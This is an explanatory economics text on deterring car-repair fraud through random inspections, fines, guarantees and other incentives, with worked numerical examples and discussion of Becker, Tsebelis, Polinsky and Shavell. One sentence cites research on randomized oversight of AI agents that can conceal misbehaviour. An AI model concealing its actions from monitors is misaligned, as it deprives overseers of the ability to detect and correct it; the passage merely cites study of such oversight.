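A year before its survey, the Department of Transportation published another large estimate, by Ephraim and colleagues, that about 40 per cent of the costs associated with car repair, or $20 billion a year, were avoidable. They built a simulation from 14 earlier studies because no single dataset covered the whole repair process. Their total includes accidents, wasted fuel and cars designed in ways that make repairs expensive. Unneeded repairs and overly frequent maintenance account for $8.5 billion, about 18 per cent of the $47 billion they estimated Americans spent on repairs and maintenance. They attributed only $2 billion to repairs sold with possible fraudulent intent.

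People also disagree about what counts as an unnecessary repair. The Secretary of Transportation complained that garages sold parts in batches when the car needed only one. Dealers replied that spark plugs wear out at about the same rate, so changing them together saves time and money. The Alabama researchers tried to allow for this by using separate categories for repairs that a mechanic might reasonably do alongside another job. Of 6,075 repairs, they judged 25 per cent unnecessary and another 10 per cent optional or recommended.

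Newer figures are not much more reliable. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says definitive statistics on repair scams are hard to track, and cites a 2023 survey in which half of 1,000 car owners said a shop had tried to sell them unnecessary repairs. The survey measures how many owners have ever suspected a garage, and most of them could not have known whether they were right.

### What regulators have found

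A regulator can afford checks that a single car owner cannot, and these benefit everyone who uses the garage, but undercover visits are still expensive. Repair bills in the 1979 survey came to only $51 a car, but that excludes the cost of the staff who prepared each car, took it to the garage and inspected it afterwards. Before *D Magazine* took its test car to any garage, it needed an experienced mechanic from the city's consumer department to supervise a tune-up and secretly label the car's parts.

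Regulators save money by visiting garages they already suspect. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, state investigators spent several months taking cars to shops that had attracted complaints. The Division of Consumer Affairs' *N.J. Consumer Affairs Goes Undercover to Auto Repair Shops* (2014) reports that two of them charged hundreds of dollars for allegedly unnecessary repairs. This is a sensible way to find offenders, but it does not show how common cheating is among all garages, and it may miss garages whose customers never notice the cheating.

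The best-known American case also began with undercover visits. In 1992 California's Bureau of Automotive Repair accused Sears of selling unnecessary repairs at its auto centres. Sears settled, and its chairman admitted that its pay and sales targets had led to mistakes but denied that the company had meant to deceive customers. Former employees of Canadian Tire, another chain, told the Automobile Protection Association about similar incentives, including commission for counter staff based on the customer's bill. Such pay gives staff a reason to recommend more work, but it does not show whether a particular employee knew a repair was unnecessary.

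Regulators have sometimes failed to distinguish dishonest garages from incompetent ones. Jesilow and O'Brien report that Michigan's consumer protection division tested repair shops for fraud and concluded that more than 70 per cent were "either incompetent or dishonest or both".

A law can make intent less important. GAO reports that Massachusetts treated it as unfair or deceptive for a garage to say repairs were necessary when they were not, or to charge for repairs it had not done. Under such a rule, an investigator with a prepared car would seem to need to prove only what the car required and what the garage said or billed. That makes cases cheaper to bring, but it exposes honest mechanics to penalties for mistakes.

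## Choosing how often to inspect and how much to fine

Occasional inspections may keep a car mechanic honest if he stands to lose enough when the owner catches him cheating. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time in some other way. A penalty therefore deters cheating if the chance of catching the cheat, multiplied by what he loses when caught, is at least as large as his gain.

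Take overcharging, which gains the mechanic $300 when he bills a minor fix as a major repair. Suppose the owner sometimes pays a second mechanic $100 to inspect the car after the repair, and that the inspection always reveals cheating and gives her proof. A mechanic she catches must return the $300 and pay a fine, F. Compared with getting away with it, he loses 300 + F. Let q be the audit rate, meaning the share of $400 bills that she has inspected. Cheating does not pay if

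q × (300 + F) ≥ 300, or q ≥ 300/(300 + F).

With no fine, she has to inspect every $400 bill. With a $700 fine, she has to inspect only 30 per cent of them, and with a $2,700 fine, only 10 per cent. Each inspection costs $100, so she spends an average of $100, $30 or $10 per bill on monitoring.

Deterring overtreatment takes less checking, because the mechanic gains only $110 from it but must still refund $300 if she catches him. The same reasoning gives an audit rate of 110/(300 + F), which is about 37 per cent with no fine and 11 per cent with a $700 fine. But the inspection is harder, because it must also establish what the car needed.

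### The case for rare checks and large fines

Becker counted three losses to society from an offence: the harm it does, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. An inspection uses up a mechanic's time, but a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender pays. Lowering the audit rate and raising the fine to match therefore saves money on inspections without changing the audited mechanic's temptation to cheat.

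Becker concluded that if offenders care only about their average gains and losses, society loses least when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the penalty is correspondingly high. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk. A 30 per cent chance of a $700 fine and a 10 per cent chance of a $2,700 fine both reduce the average profit from overcharging to zero, but a cautious mechanic would fear the second more.

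But the savings shrink quickly as the fine rises. The first $700 of the fine saves the owner $70 a bill, and the next $2,000 saves another $20. Raising the fine by a further $27,000, to $29,700, would lower the audit rate to 1 per cent but save only $9 more. And a small garage might be unable to pay such a fine.

Becker himself had reservations about combining rare detection with extreme punishment. Estimates for seven serious crimes suggested that offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment. In his theory, this means that they like risk, at least at the punishments then in force. A moderate chance of a moderate penalty deters such people more than a tiny chance of an extreme one. He added that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high. Society may also dislike treating the few offenders it catches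 so much worse than the many it misses.

### Checking some bills at random

The owner can save more by inspecting only $400 bills, since no mechanic overcharges by sending a $100 bill. If half of her visits end in a $100 bill, inspecting 30 per cent of the $400 bills costs her an average of $15 a visit.

Robert Townsend analysed this kind of selective checking in 1979. Earlier models mostly assumed that the principal either knew exactly what the agent had done or knew nothing about it. Harris and Raviv (1979) describe Townsend's model as an intermediate case, in which one party can pay to learn exactly what the other knows. In the basic form of Townsend's model, the principal always checks some reports and never checks others. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that she generally does better to check at random.

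The mechanic must also be unable to predict which bills the owner will inspect. If she inspects every third $400 bill, she checks 33 per cent of them, which is enough to deter cheating when the fine is $700. But a mechanic who works out the pattern can safely cheat on the bills she skips.

### Mirrlees and the very rare, very severe penalty

A principal may not need inspections if the result sometimes reveals that the agent misbehaved. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, Mirrlees (1999) studied agents whose actions nobody can observe and whose results depend partly on luck. He gave conditions under which a contract based only on results can come as close as one likes to the contract the principal would write if she could observe everything.

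Such a contract punishes only results that are very unlikely unless the agent has misbehaved. Suppose the mechanic can save $190 by doing the major repair carelessly, without anyone seeing. Ten per cent of careful repairs and 20 per cent of careless ones fail within a year. Carelessness raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, so the penalty for a failure must be $1,900 to make care worthwhile. But a careful mechanic would also pay it one time in ten, an average of $190 a repair.

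Now suppose the engine seizes on the first day after 1 in 10,000 careful repairs and 1 in 100 careless ones. A penalty of about $19,200 for a first-day seizure deters carelessness just as well, and the careful mechanic pays an average of less than $2 per repair. He needs little extra pay to accept such a contract, unless the risk of a $19,200 penalty worries him a lot.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, calls this approach "boiling in oil". His example is a company that threatens to fire an executive if it ever skips a dividend. The threat works well if the company can run short of money only when the executive has both shirked and been unlucky, because a hard-working executive is then in no danger of being fired. The approach does not help against overcharging, because overcharging does not affect how the car runs.

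### When the owner cannot promise to check

So far the owner has kept to her audit rate, but she may not want to. Suppose the fine is $700 and she announces that she will inspect 30 per cent of $400 bills. If the mechanic believes her and stops cheating, she will expect the next $400 bill to be honest. Inspecting it would cost her $100 and only confirm what she already believes, so she would rather skip the inspection. If the mechanic expects her to skip it, he will start cheating again.

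In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) analysed the same difficulty using the example of police and speeding drivers. He argued that economists following Becker had treated the police like the weather, which does not respond to what people do, whereas police ease off when drivers obey the law. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

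In the garage, this becomes what economists call an inspection game. The owner pays $100 for an inspection and gets $300 back if the bill is dishonest, while the state keeps the fine. If c is the share of $400 bills that are dishonest, she gains from checking only when

c × 300 > 100, or c > 1/3.

In the earlier example, where only one in four bills was dishonest, an inspection was not worth what it cost her. With a fine of F dollars, the mechanic gains from cheating only if she inspects less than 300/(300 + F) of the bills, which is 30 per cent when the fine is $700.

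Suppose half of all cars have the minor fault. If the mechanic inflated every one of those bills, the owner would always check. He would then stop cheating, she would stop checking, and he would start again. The outcome is stable only when both act unpredictably, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change, which economists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Here, she inspects 30 per cent of the $400 bills. Out of 100 cars, the mechanic sends 50 honest $400 bills for major repairs, 25 inflated $400 bills and 25 honest $100 bills, so one in three of the $400 bills is dishonest.

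If the fine rises to $2,700, the owner's inspection still costs $100 and can still recover $300, so she is willing to check only if at least one bill in three is dishonest. The rate of cheating therefore stays the same, while her audit rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Tsebelis concluded more generally that heavier penalties reduce enforcement and leave the number of offences unchanged. He accepted that higher speeding fines might make drivers slow down at first, but only until the police noticed and cut back their patrols.

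He also applied the argument to organisations. Managers who raise both rewards and penalties will not get better behaviour from their subordinates in the long run, but can monitor them less. To reduce misbehaviour, managers have to change the incentives of whoever does the monitoring. If the second mechanic charged $60 instead of $100, for example, dishonest bills would fall from one in three to one in five.

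### Letting the owner keep the fine

Paying the fine to the owner also gives her more reason to check. Catching a dishonest bill is now worth 300 + F to her, so cheating settles at 100/(300 + F). Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that when each side tries to outsmart the other, changing one side's incentives affects only the other side's behavior. Here a larger fine changes both sides' incentives, so both cheating and checking fall.

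| Fine | $400 bills inspected | Average inspection cost per $400 bill | Dishonest $400 bills if the state keeps the fine | Dishonest $400 bills if the owner keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | $75 | 33% | 25% |
| $700 | 30% | $30 | 33% | 10% |
| $2,700 | 10% | $10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| $29,700 | 1% | $1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The $100 fine amounts to making a dishonest mechanic reimburse the owner for the inspection. Even this fine lowers cheating from a third of the bills to a quarter.

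If the state keeps the fine, the owner loses an average of $100 on each $400 bill, however large the fine is, because she either pays $100 for an inspection or skips it and loses $300 one time in three. If she could commit to inspecting 30 per cent of bills at a $700 fine, the mechanic would stop cheating and she would spend an average of $30 a bill, which is $70 less than without the commitment.

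Letting the owner keep the fine is worth just as much. If one bill in ten is dishonest, an owner who does not check loses an average of $30 per bill. But some cheating continues, and keeping the fine gives her a motive to accuse an honest mechanic.

### Do heavier penalties really leave cheating unchanged?

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that Tsebelis's result fails if the policy-maker moves first. An owner who can commit to inspecting slightly more than 30 per cent of bills will stop the cheating altogether at a $700 fine, and a larger fine would let her do so at lower cost. They also found that even when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only for small changes in incentives and only when the policy-maker chooses from separate options, such as inspecting or not.

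Tsebelis had argued that his result also held when one side moved first, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. This assumes that the police can go back on their choice, so the disagreement is about whether an inspector can keep checking after the cheating has stopped.

Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not firmly established that heavier penalties deter crime. This only weakly supports his theory, because researchers would have been just as uncertain if heavier penalties did deter crime but the effect was hard to measure.

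*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a more direct test in a laboratory. The 196 participants, recruited at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check and earned 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. Participants played 30 rounds with changing partners, some starting with the low penalty and others with the high one.

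In the game's equilibrium, half the players steal whatever the penalty, and inspections fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the penalty rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

| Penalty | Behaviour | Predicted | Observed when the low penalty came first | Observed when the high penalty came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Theft | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
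| 6 points | Inspection | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| 25 points | Theft | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| 25 points | Inspection | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis had predicted, but it also reduced theft. Neither side consistently chose what would earn it the most on average. At the high penalty, inspectors checked so often that stealing lost money on average, yet at least a third of the potential thieves usually stole. At the low penalty, theft was common enough to make every inspection worthwhile on average, yet inspectors skipped nearly half of them.

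Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. They simulated players who combined calculation with random choice, and found that a roughly even mix matched the data well. But random choice pulls every rate towards 50 per cent, so the match is weak evidence of which mistakes people were making.

In a more recent experiment, heavier penalties did not reduce checking. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about €9, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 per cent, and higher chances cost more. The potential taker knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection.

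Enforcers tended to pick a higher chance of detection for heavier sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. They earned nothing for catching anyone, so they probably acted out of concern for the charity or a wish to see takers punished. The garage owner, by contrast, is trying to save money. Only four of the 151 groups that could choose a sanction chose the heaviest one, so the evidence on it is also limited.

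The potential takers did not notice the extra checking. About a third expected more checking when sanctions were heavier, about a third expected less, and the rest saw no clear connection. Heavier sanctions still discouraged taking. But an owner who quietly inspects more bills may not deter her mechanic until he learns of it, so she has good reason to announce her audit rate if she can make him believe it.

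### Who can commit to checking

An owner with one car will find that difficult. She may see only a few $400 bills over the life of the car, so the mechanic has no record to show whether she keeps her word. She also saves $100 every time she breaks her word.

A company with a fleet of vans can commit to inspections more easily. Suppose it receives 200 bills of $400 a year from one garage, and the fine is $700. Inspecting 30 per cent of the bills costs $6,000 a year. Without commitment, the company would lose an average of $100 a bill, or $20,000 a year. It could still save money this month by skipping its inspections, but the garage would eventually notice that nobody was questioning its bills. If the company paid the second mechanic $6,000 in advance for 60 inspections, it would save nothing by skipping one.

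Insurers that pay for many repairs at the same garages can do something similar, for instance by using a lottery to choose which bills to inspect. Regulators can commit to inspections through fixed budgets and staff, but they do not always act as if they were committed. Tsebelis thought regulatory agencies, like the police, prefer to relax when companies obey the rules. A regulator that targets suspected garages, as New Jersey's did, could add a fixed number of random visits to give other garages a reason to stay honest.

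The company must be willing to punish as well as inspect. Suppose it discovers an inflated bill, and the garage offers to refund the $300 and pay another $200 if the company drops the matter. The state would keep the $700 fine, so the company is better off accepting. But once the garage expects such settlements, it loses only $500 when caught, and the necessary audit rate rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Rasmusen notes that punishments written into contracts often fail this way, because both sides would rather renegotiate.

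Hiring someone to do the checking can create another principal–agent problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* considers an authority that sees how many offenders its monitor catches, but not how hard he looks or how much misbehaviour there is. Suppose a garage sends out 1,000 bills. A monitor who checks 10 per cent of them when 200 are dishonest will catch about 20. One who checks 40 per cent, and so deters all but 50 dishonest bills, will also catch about 20. The authority cannot tell the two apart, so a monitor who dislikes the work will check fewer bills. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* finds that raising the expected punishment in these conditions can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the most checking that the authority can get from its monitor. The fleet company can partly avoid the problem by asking for a written report on each of the 60 vans it pays the second mechanic to inspect, though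 the reports may not show how careful the inspections were.

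## Finding the ceiling on the penalty

A heavier fine for overcharging lets a car owner inspect fewer bills, but only up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, start from Becker's rule that the best fine is the largest possible, but give several reasons a smaller fine may be better. For example, if offenders dislike risk, a rare but ruinous fine puts an extra burden on them, which Polinsky and Shavell count as a loss to society.

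### What the mechanic can pay

Suppose a mechanic overcharges a customer by $300 and, after returning the money, has only $1,200 left for a court to take. The lowest audit rate that deters him is 300/(300 + 1,200), or 20 per cent. A fine of $29,700 would deter him at an audit rate of 1 per cent if he could pay it. But he can lose only $1,500 in total, so at that rate his expected loss is $15, against a gain of $300.

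Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. The threat of owing $100,000 affects his behaviour no more than the threat of owing $30,000. In Shavell's model, such people take too little care and engage in too many risky activities.

The problem is smaller if people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. The mechanic saves $190 by doing a major repair carelessly, which raises the chance of failure from 10 to 20 per cent. If he must pay $1,200 for every failed repair, carelessness adds $120 to his average payments, which is less than he saves, so he still gains by being careless. If he owes the $1,200 only when a court finds that he was careless, he pays nothing after a careful repair but an average of $240 after a careless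 one. That is more than he saves, so he takes care. However, the court must then be able to recognise a careless repair, which usually takes an expert.

Shavell considers several ways to raise the limit. The state could require every garage to own at least $30,000, but this would exclude honest mechanics who have less, even though they would rarely owe anyone money. Shavell repeats this warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Compulsory insurance is easier on small garages because they need only afford the premium. It also encourages careful repairs if the insurer can see how a garage works and charge careless ones more. If the insurer cannot see this, insured mechanics may take less care than uninsured ones, who risk their own $1,200. Few mechanics would buy full cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses beyond what they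 own. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on such losses.

A court can also fine the garage instead of the mechanic it employs. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the fine falls only on an employee who cannot pay it, he and his employer together escape part of the penalty. But a garage owner may hide money with relatives or related companies. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, if a court investigates one in four offenders who plead poverty, the fine for lying about wealth is four times the original fine.

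Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Rasmusen gives the example of Macaulay's draft of the Indian Penal Code, which made it a crime to break a contract to carry passengers. The men who carried travellers in palanquins, or covered litters, were too poor to pay damages if they abandoned their passengers in desolate places. But prison is expensive for society, so Polinsky and Shavell would use fines first and add prison only if the harm it prevents is large enough. Wealth limits the fines a court can impose on people. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that an AI provider, by contrast, chooses the scale of its system's penalties.

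### Fining honest mechanics

Inspections sometimes miss cheating and sometimes flag honest mechanics. Suppose a regulator inspects one $400 bill from each of 1,000 mechanics, 100 of whom have cheated. If the inspections flag 90 per cent of the cheats and 10 per cent of the 900 honest mechanics, they flag 90 people from each group, so half of the people flagged are honest.

The share of flagged mechanics who are honest rises as cheating becomes rarer. If only 1 per cent of the mechanics had cheated, the same inspection would flag nine cheats and 99 honest mechanics. If a regulator deters cheating, most of the mechanics it accuses will therefore be innocent, unless its inspections also become more accurate.

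Honest mechanics will try to recover the cost of wrongful fines through their prices. With a $1,200 fine and inspections that catch only 90 per cent of cheats, the owner needs an audit rate of about 22 per cent instead of 20. About one honest $400 bill in 45 will then lead to a wrongful penalty of $1,500, including the refund, or an average of $33 a bill. To earn as much as before, an honest mechanic would have to charge about $437 for the major repair. The increase is more than $33 because a higher price makes overcharging more profitable, so the owner has to inspect more often.

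A heavier fine does not reduce the $33. With a fine of $29,700, the regulator could inspect so few bills that only one honest bill in 900 would lead to a wrongful penalty, but that penalty would be $30,000. A large chain could treat this as a business expense. The owner of a small garage might stop doing major repairs, or turn away customers who insist on inspections. Polinsky and Shavell list this loss of honest business as a cost of mistaken convictions, separate from their effect on deterrence.

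Wrongful fines are an even greater problem at the equal-markup prices of $100 and $290, which discourage overtreatment. A mechanic then gains $190 by overcharging, and with a fine large enough to deter this, an honest mechanic loses an average of $21 per major repair to wrongful fines, more than half of the $40 margin.

Mistakes can also weaken deterrence, because a mechanic gains less from being careful if he may be fined anyway. Polinsky and Shavell attribute this result to the economist Ivan Png. Wrongful fines on $400 bills don't make overcharging more attractive, because an honest mechanic would submit a $100 bill, which nobody inspects. But a careful major repair and a careless one both produce a $400 bill, so a careful mechanic can be wrongly fined. If the fine for carelessness is $1,200 and inspections are always right, a mechanic who would save $190 by being careless takes care when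 the owner inspects 16 per cent of repairs. If inspections miss 10 per cent of careless repairs and wrongly flag 10 per cent of careful ones, the owner has to inspect 20 per cent.

A second inspection of flagged bills can prevent most wrongful fines. Suppose the regulator fines only mechanics whom two inspectors flag independently. Of the original 1,000 mechanics, it would fine 81 cheats and nine honest ones. The audit rate needed to deter overcharging rises from 22 to 25 per cent, but the average wrongful loss on an honest bill falls from $33 to less than $4. The second inspection helps less if the inspectors tend to make the same mistakes, for instance when an unusual fault misleads them both.

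### Leaving room for bigger frauds

If every fraud carries the maximum penalty, a mechanic who has decided to cheat might as well cheat on a larger scale. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the extra discouragement from committing a worse offence marginal deterrence.

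Suppose a mechanic can inflate a bill by $100 or $300, and either fraud carries a $1,200 fine on top of the refund. The owner can afford to inspect only 15 per cent of the bills. If the mechanic inflates a bill by $100, he loses $95 on average, because he has a 15 per cent chance of having to pay $1,300. If he inflates it by $300, he gains $75 on average, because he collects another $200 and would have to pay only another $200 if she caught him.

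She could make him prefer the smaller fraud by cutting its fine to $66, so that he earns slightly more on average from inflating a bill by $100 than by $300. When he gets away with it, she loses $100 instead of $300, but the lower fine makes profitable a fraud that the full fine would have prevented. Polinsky and Shavell warn of this conflict between steering offenders towards lesser offences and deterring them altogether.

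Inspecting larger bills more often avoids the conflict. With a $1,200 fine, the owner can stop both frauds by inspecting 20 per cent of the bills that could include a $300 overcharge and 8 per cent of those that could include only a $100 overcharge. Stigler likewise expects the state to be more persistent in pursuing people who commit larger crimes.

If one inspection can also reveal several kinds of cheating, the less profitable kinds do not need the maximum fine. An owner who already inspects 20 per cent of $400 bills to prevent overcharging can also prevent overtreatment if the inspector can tell what the car needed. The mechanic gains only $110 from overtreatment, so a total penalty of $550 is enough. The $300 he must refund counts towards this, so the fine need only be $250.

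### What it costs to collect

A car owner who discovers a $300 overcharge still has to get her money back. Suppose a written report from the second mechanic would cost her $150, and court fees and a day off work would cost another $250. If the state keeps the fine, she would spend $400 to recover at most $300. She is better off accepting the loss, and a mechanic who knows this has little reason to worry that she will discover the overcharge.

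Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. For a harm of $300, a 20 per cent chance of detection and a cost of $400, the fine comes to $1,900, but this mechanic can pay only $1,500.

Letting the owner keep the fine gives her a reason to sue. She would receive $1,500 if she won, so a case costing $400 is worth bringing if her chance of winning is better than 27 per cent. But a heavier fine probably makes the case more expensive. A mechanic facing a $700 fine may just pay it, while one facing $29,700 has good reason to hire a lawyer and an expert of his own.

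Some enforcement costs disappear if deterrence works. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate costs that rise with the number of offenders from those that do not. The owner pays for inspections even if every mechanic is honest, but she goes to court only if she catches one cheating. Threatening an expensive lawsuit can therefore cost her little if mechanics believe she would sue.

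### Hiding the evidence

A mechanic who faces a heavy fine can stop cheating or try harder to hide it. The Calgary garage that handed a tester worn spark plugs from another car shows how easily a mechanic can fake evidence. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders spend money to avoid being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that heavier penalties discourage violations but also encourage the remaining violators to hide theirs better.

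Suppose the owner inspects only 10 per cent of $400 repair bills, too few to stop overcharging. For $40, a mechanic can find worn parts from another car and pass them off as parts from her car, which halves the chance that an inspection exposes him.

| | $300 fine | $1,200 fine |
|---|---|---|
| His average loss if he hides nothing | $60 | $150 |
| His average loss if he swaps the parts, including the $40 | $70 | $115 |
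| His cheaper choice | Hide nothing | Swap the parts |
| Share of inflated bills that inspections expose | 10% | 5% |
| His average profit from an inflated bill | $240 | $185 |

The heavier fine halves the share of frauds the owner catches, but it still makes cheating less profitable. Sanchirico makes the same point about deterrence. An offender hides his offence because he is better off doing so than facing the full risk of punishment, but a heavier penalty still leaves him worse off than a lighter one.

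The number of mechanics an owner catches is therefore a poor measure of how many are cheating. Suppose the heavier fine reduces inflated bills from 300 to 200, and the number she catches falls from 30 to 10. The drop in catches exaggerates the improvement. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008) describes a model in which tougher policies lead to fewer arrests even though crime may increase. The maximum fine is still best in that model if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often they are punished than to how severely.

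Hiding also means the owner has to inspect more bills to deter cheating. With a $1,200 fine, she would have to inspect about 35 per cent of $400 bills if the mechanic could swap parts, compared with 20 per cent if he could not. The extra inspections therefore use up some of the money she hoped to save by raising the fine.

Sanchirico considers the effort of hiding a waste because people could have put it into something useful. He mentions allegations that Rambus, a chip manufacturer, held an annual "shred day" on which employees destroyed documents and, at least once, received pizza, beer and champagne. Not writing things down can also do harm. Union Pacific's manual told staff investigating accidents at rail crossings that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". A garage that stops recording which parts it has replaced may be harder to convict, but its mechanics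 will know less about earlier repairs when the car comes back.

Sanchirico argues that a mechanic who faces a fine for swapping parts has more reason to hide the swap. To discourage every layer of deception, courts would have to punish the cover-up more than the original offence, and covering up the cover-up more still, but they can rarely tell these layers apart. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* adds that some ways of avoiding punishment, such as never creating a record, are impossible or impractical to punish. Penalising the others does not necessarily reduce hiding overall or improve deterrence.

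Sanchirico prefers to make hiding less effective. An owner could secretly mark her spark plugs and photograph other parts before taking the car in. If this lets an inspection expose 90 per cent of swaps instead of half, swapping parts is no longer worth $40 to the mechanic when the owner inspects 20 per cent of bills. She can then go back to that rate without raising the fine.

A smaller penalty for mechanics who admit to cheating can also reduce the incentive to hide it. If the owner inspects 20 per cent of bills and the total penalty is $1,500, a cheat expects to lose $300. The owner could let a mechanic who confesses before an inspection return a $300 overcharge without paying a fine. Cheating would still earn him nothing on average, and she would save the cost of proving it. But Sanchirico notes that offenders may confess to small violations to distract from large ones. Jensen, Kvaloy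 and colleagues (2013) also found, in a model of companies that collude to fix prices, that higher fines may lead to larger overcharges instead of more deterrence when companies can receive leniency for confessing.

### Dismissal, licences and reputation

A mechanic with only $1,200 in the bank may have a job or business worth much more to him. The threat of losing it can deter him when a fine cannot. Polinsky and Shavell note that taking away a business's right to operate also prevents it from doing further harm, whether or not the threat deters anyone.

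Suppose a company sends a garage 200 vans a year for major repairs, and the garage makes a profit of $150 on each, or $30,000 a year. If the garage could quickly replace half of that profit with work from other customers, losing the contract would cost it $15,000. The company could then deter a $300 overcharge by inspecting 2 per cent of bills, or four a year, instead of the 40 it would need with a $1,200 fine. But the threat weakens as the contract nears its end, and it is worthless if the garage can replace all the work at once. An owner with one car has much less business to withdraw, which may be one reason the prospect of repeat business made little difference in Schneider's tests.

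Dismissing an employee has the same weakness, as Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) showed in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. They considered employers who cannot cheaply observe how hard their workers are trying. If a mechanic can immediately find another job at the same wage, he loses nothing if he is dismissed. One garage can make its jobs worth keeping by paying more than its rivals, but the rivals have the same reason to raise their wages. As wages rise, garages hire fewer mechanics, and some mechanics who want work cannot find it. Dismissal then becomes a penalty because a dismissed mechanic faces a period of unemployment.

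Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, writes the result as a formula for the lowest wage at which an employee prefers to work properly. Leaving out interest, it is

w ≥ z + e + (b/u) × (e/q).

Here w is the weekly wage, z is what the mechanic receives when out of work, and e is what he would gain each week by shirking. b is the weekly chance that he loses his job for a reason unrelated to shirking, u is the unemployment rate, and q is the weekly chance that his employer catches him shirking.

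Suppose a mechanic would receive $300 a week when out of work and values shirking at $100 a week. Each week, 0.5 per cent of jobs end for reasons unrelated to shirking, and a shirker has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. Unemployment is 5 per cent. To deter him from shirking, the garage must pay him at least $600 a week. At that wage, dismissal costs him about $2,000, and a 5 per cent chance of losing $2,000 just offsets the $100 he gains from shirking. If unemployment falls to 2.5 per cent, he can find another job sooner, and the necessary wage rises to $800. If unemployment stays at 5 per cent and the garage doubles its chance of catching him, $500 is enough.

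Rasmusen suggests this may explain why employers turn away overqualified applicants, who could easily find other work after being fired. In a town with a shortage of mechanics, the threat of dismissal will probably do little to keep them honest.

Dismissal and the loss of a licence also make false accusations more harmful. If half the mechanics an inspection flags are honest, closing every flagged garage would put as many honest mechanics out of business as dishonest ones. A regulator should therefore demand stronger proof before taking away a licence than before ordering a $300 refund.

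### Estimating the largest usable penalty

A car owner or company can use these steps to estimate the largest penalty it can really impose and how many bills to inspect.

1. Estimate the mechanic's gain from the most profitable fraud worth preventing. For overcharging at the garage's prices, this is $300.
2. Work out what he could lose on top of returning that money. Include only fines he could pay and future earnings he could not replace elsewhere. For the owner with one car, this is $1,200, for a total loss of $1,500.
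3. Leave out any penalty that would not be worth pursuing. If the state keeps the fine and a lawsuit costs $400, the owner should not count on the $1,200.
4. Estimate how many frauds an inspection would expose. Divide the mechanic's gain by the total penalty multiplied by that share. If inspections expose 90 per cent of frauds, the audit rate is 300/(1,500 × 0.9), or 22 per cent.
5. Repeat the calculation for a mechanic who hides the evidence, after subtracting the cost of hiding from his gain. If he can spend $40 to reduce the share exposed to 50 per cent, the audit rate is 260/(1,500 × 0.5), or 35 per cent. Use the higher of the two rates.
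6. Multiply the audit rate by the share of honest bills that an inspection wrongly flags and by the total penalty. With 10 per cent wrongly flagged, an honest mechanic loses an average of $52 on each $400 bill. If he would refuse the work on those terms, improve the inspections or reduce the penalty and start again.

If the audit rate comes out above 100 per cent, even inspecting every bill would not deter the mechanic.

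## Choosing substitutes for inspection and punishment

A car owner who cannot inspect enough bills or threaten a large enough fine can still reduce the mechanic's reason to cheat. She can ask for a guarantee, change how she pays, buy the diagnosis from someone else, or choose her garage more carefully.

### Guarantees

A mechanic gains $190 if he bills $400 for the major repair a car needs but does only the minor fix. If he has guaranteed the repair, the owner can bring the car back and have him do the major repair for free. That costs him $250, so cheating leaves him $60 worse off.

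The guarantee costs the mechanic $250 per claim, so it deters him only if at least 76 per cent of cheated owners come back to claim (190/250). If he promises to refund the whole $400 instead, 48 per cent is enough, but the owner then has to find another garage.

Guarantees do less to prevent careless work, because many careless repairs last. In the earlier example, the mechanic saved $190 by being careless, which raised the chance of failure within a year from 10 to 20 per cent. A one-year guarantee costs a careful mechanic an average of $25 a repair and a careless one $50. The extra $25 is far less than the $190 he saves, so it won't make him careful, and he will probably add the cost of the guarantee to his prices.

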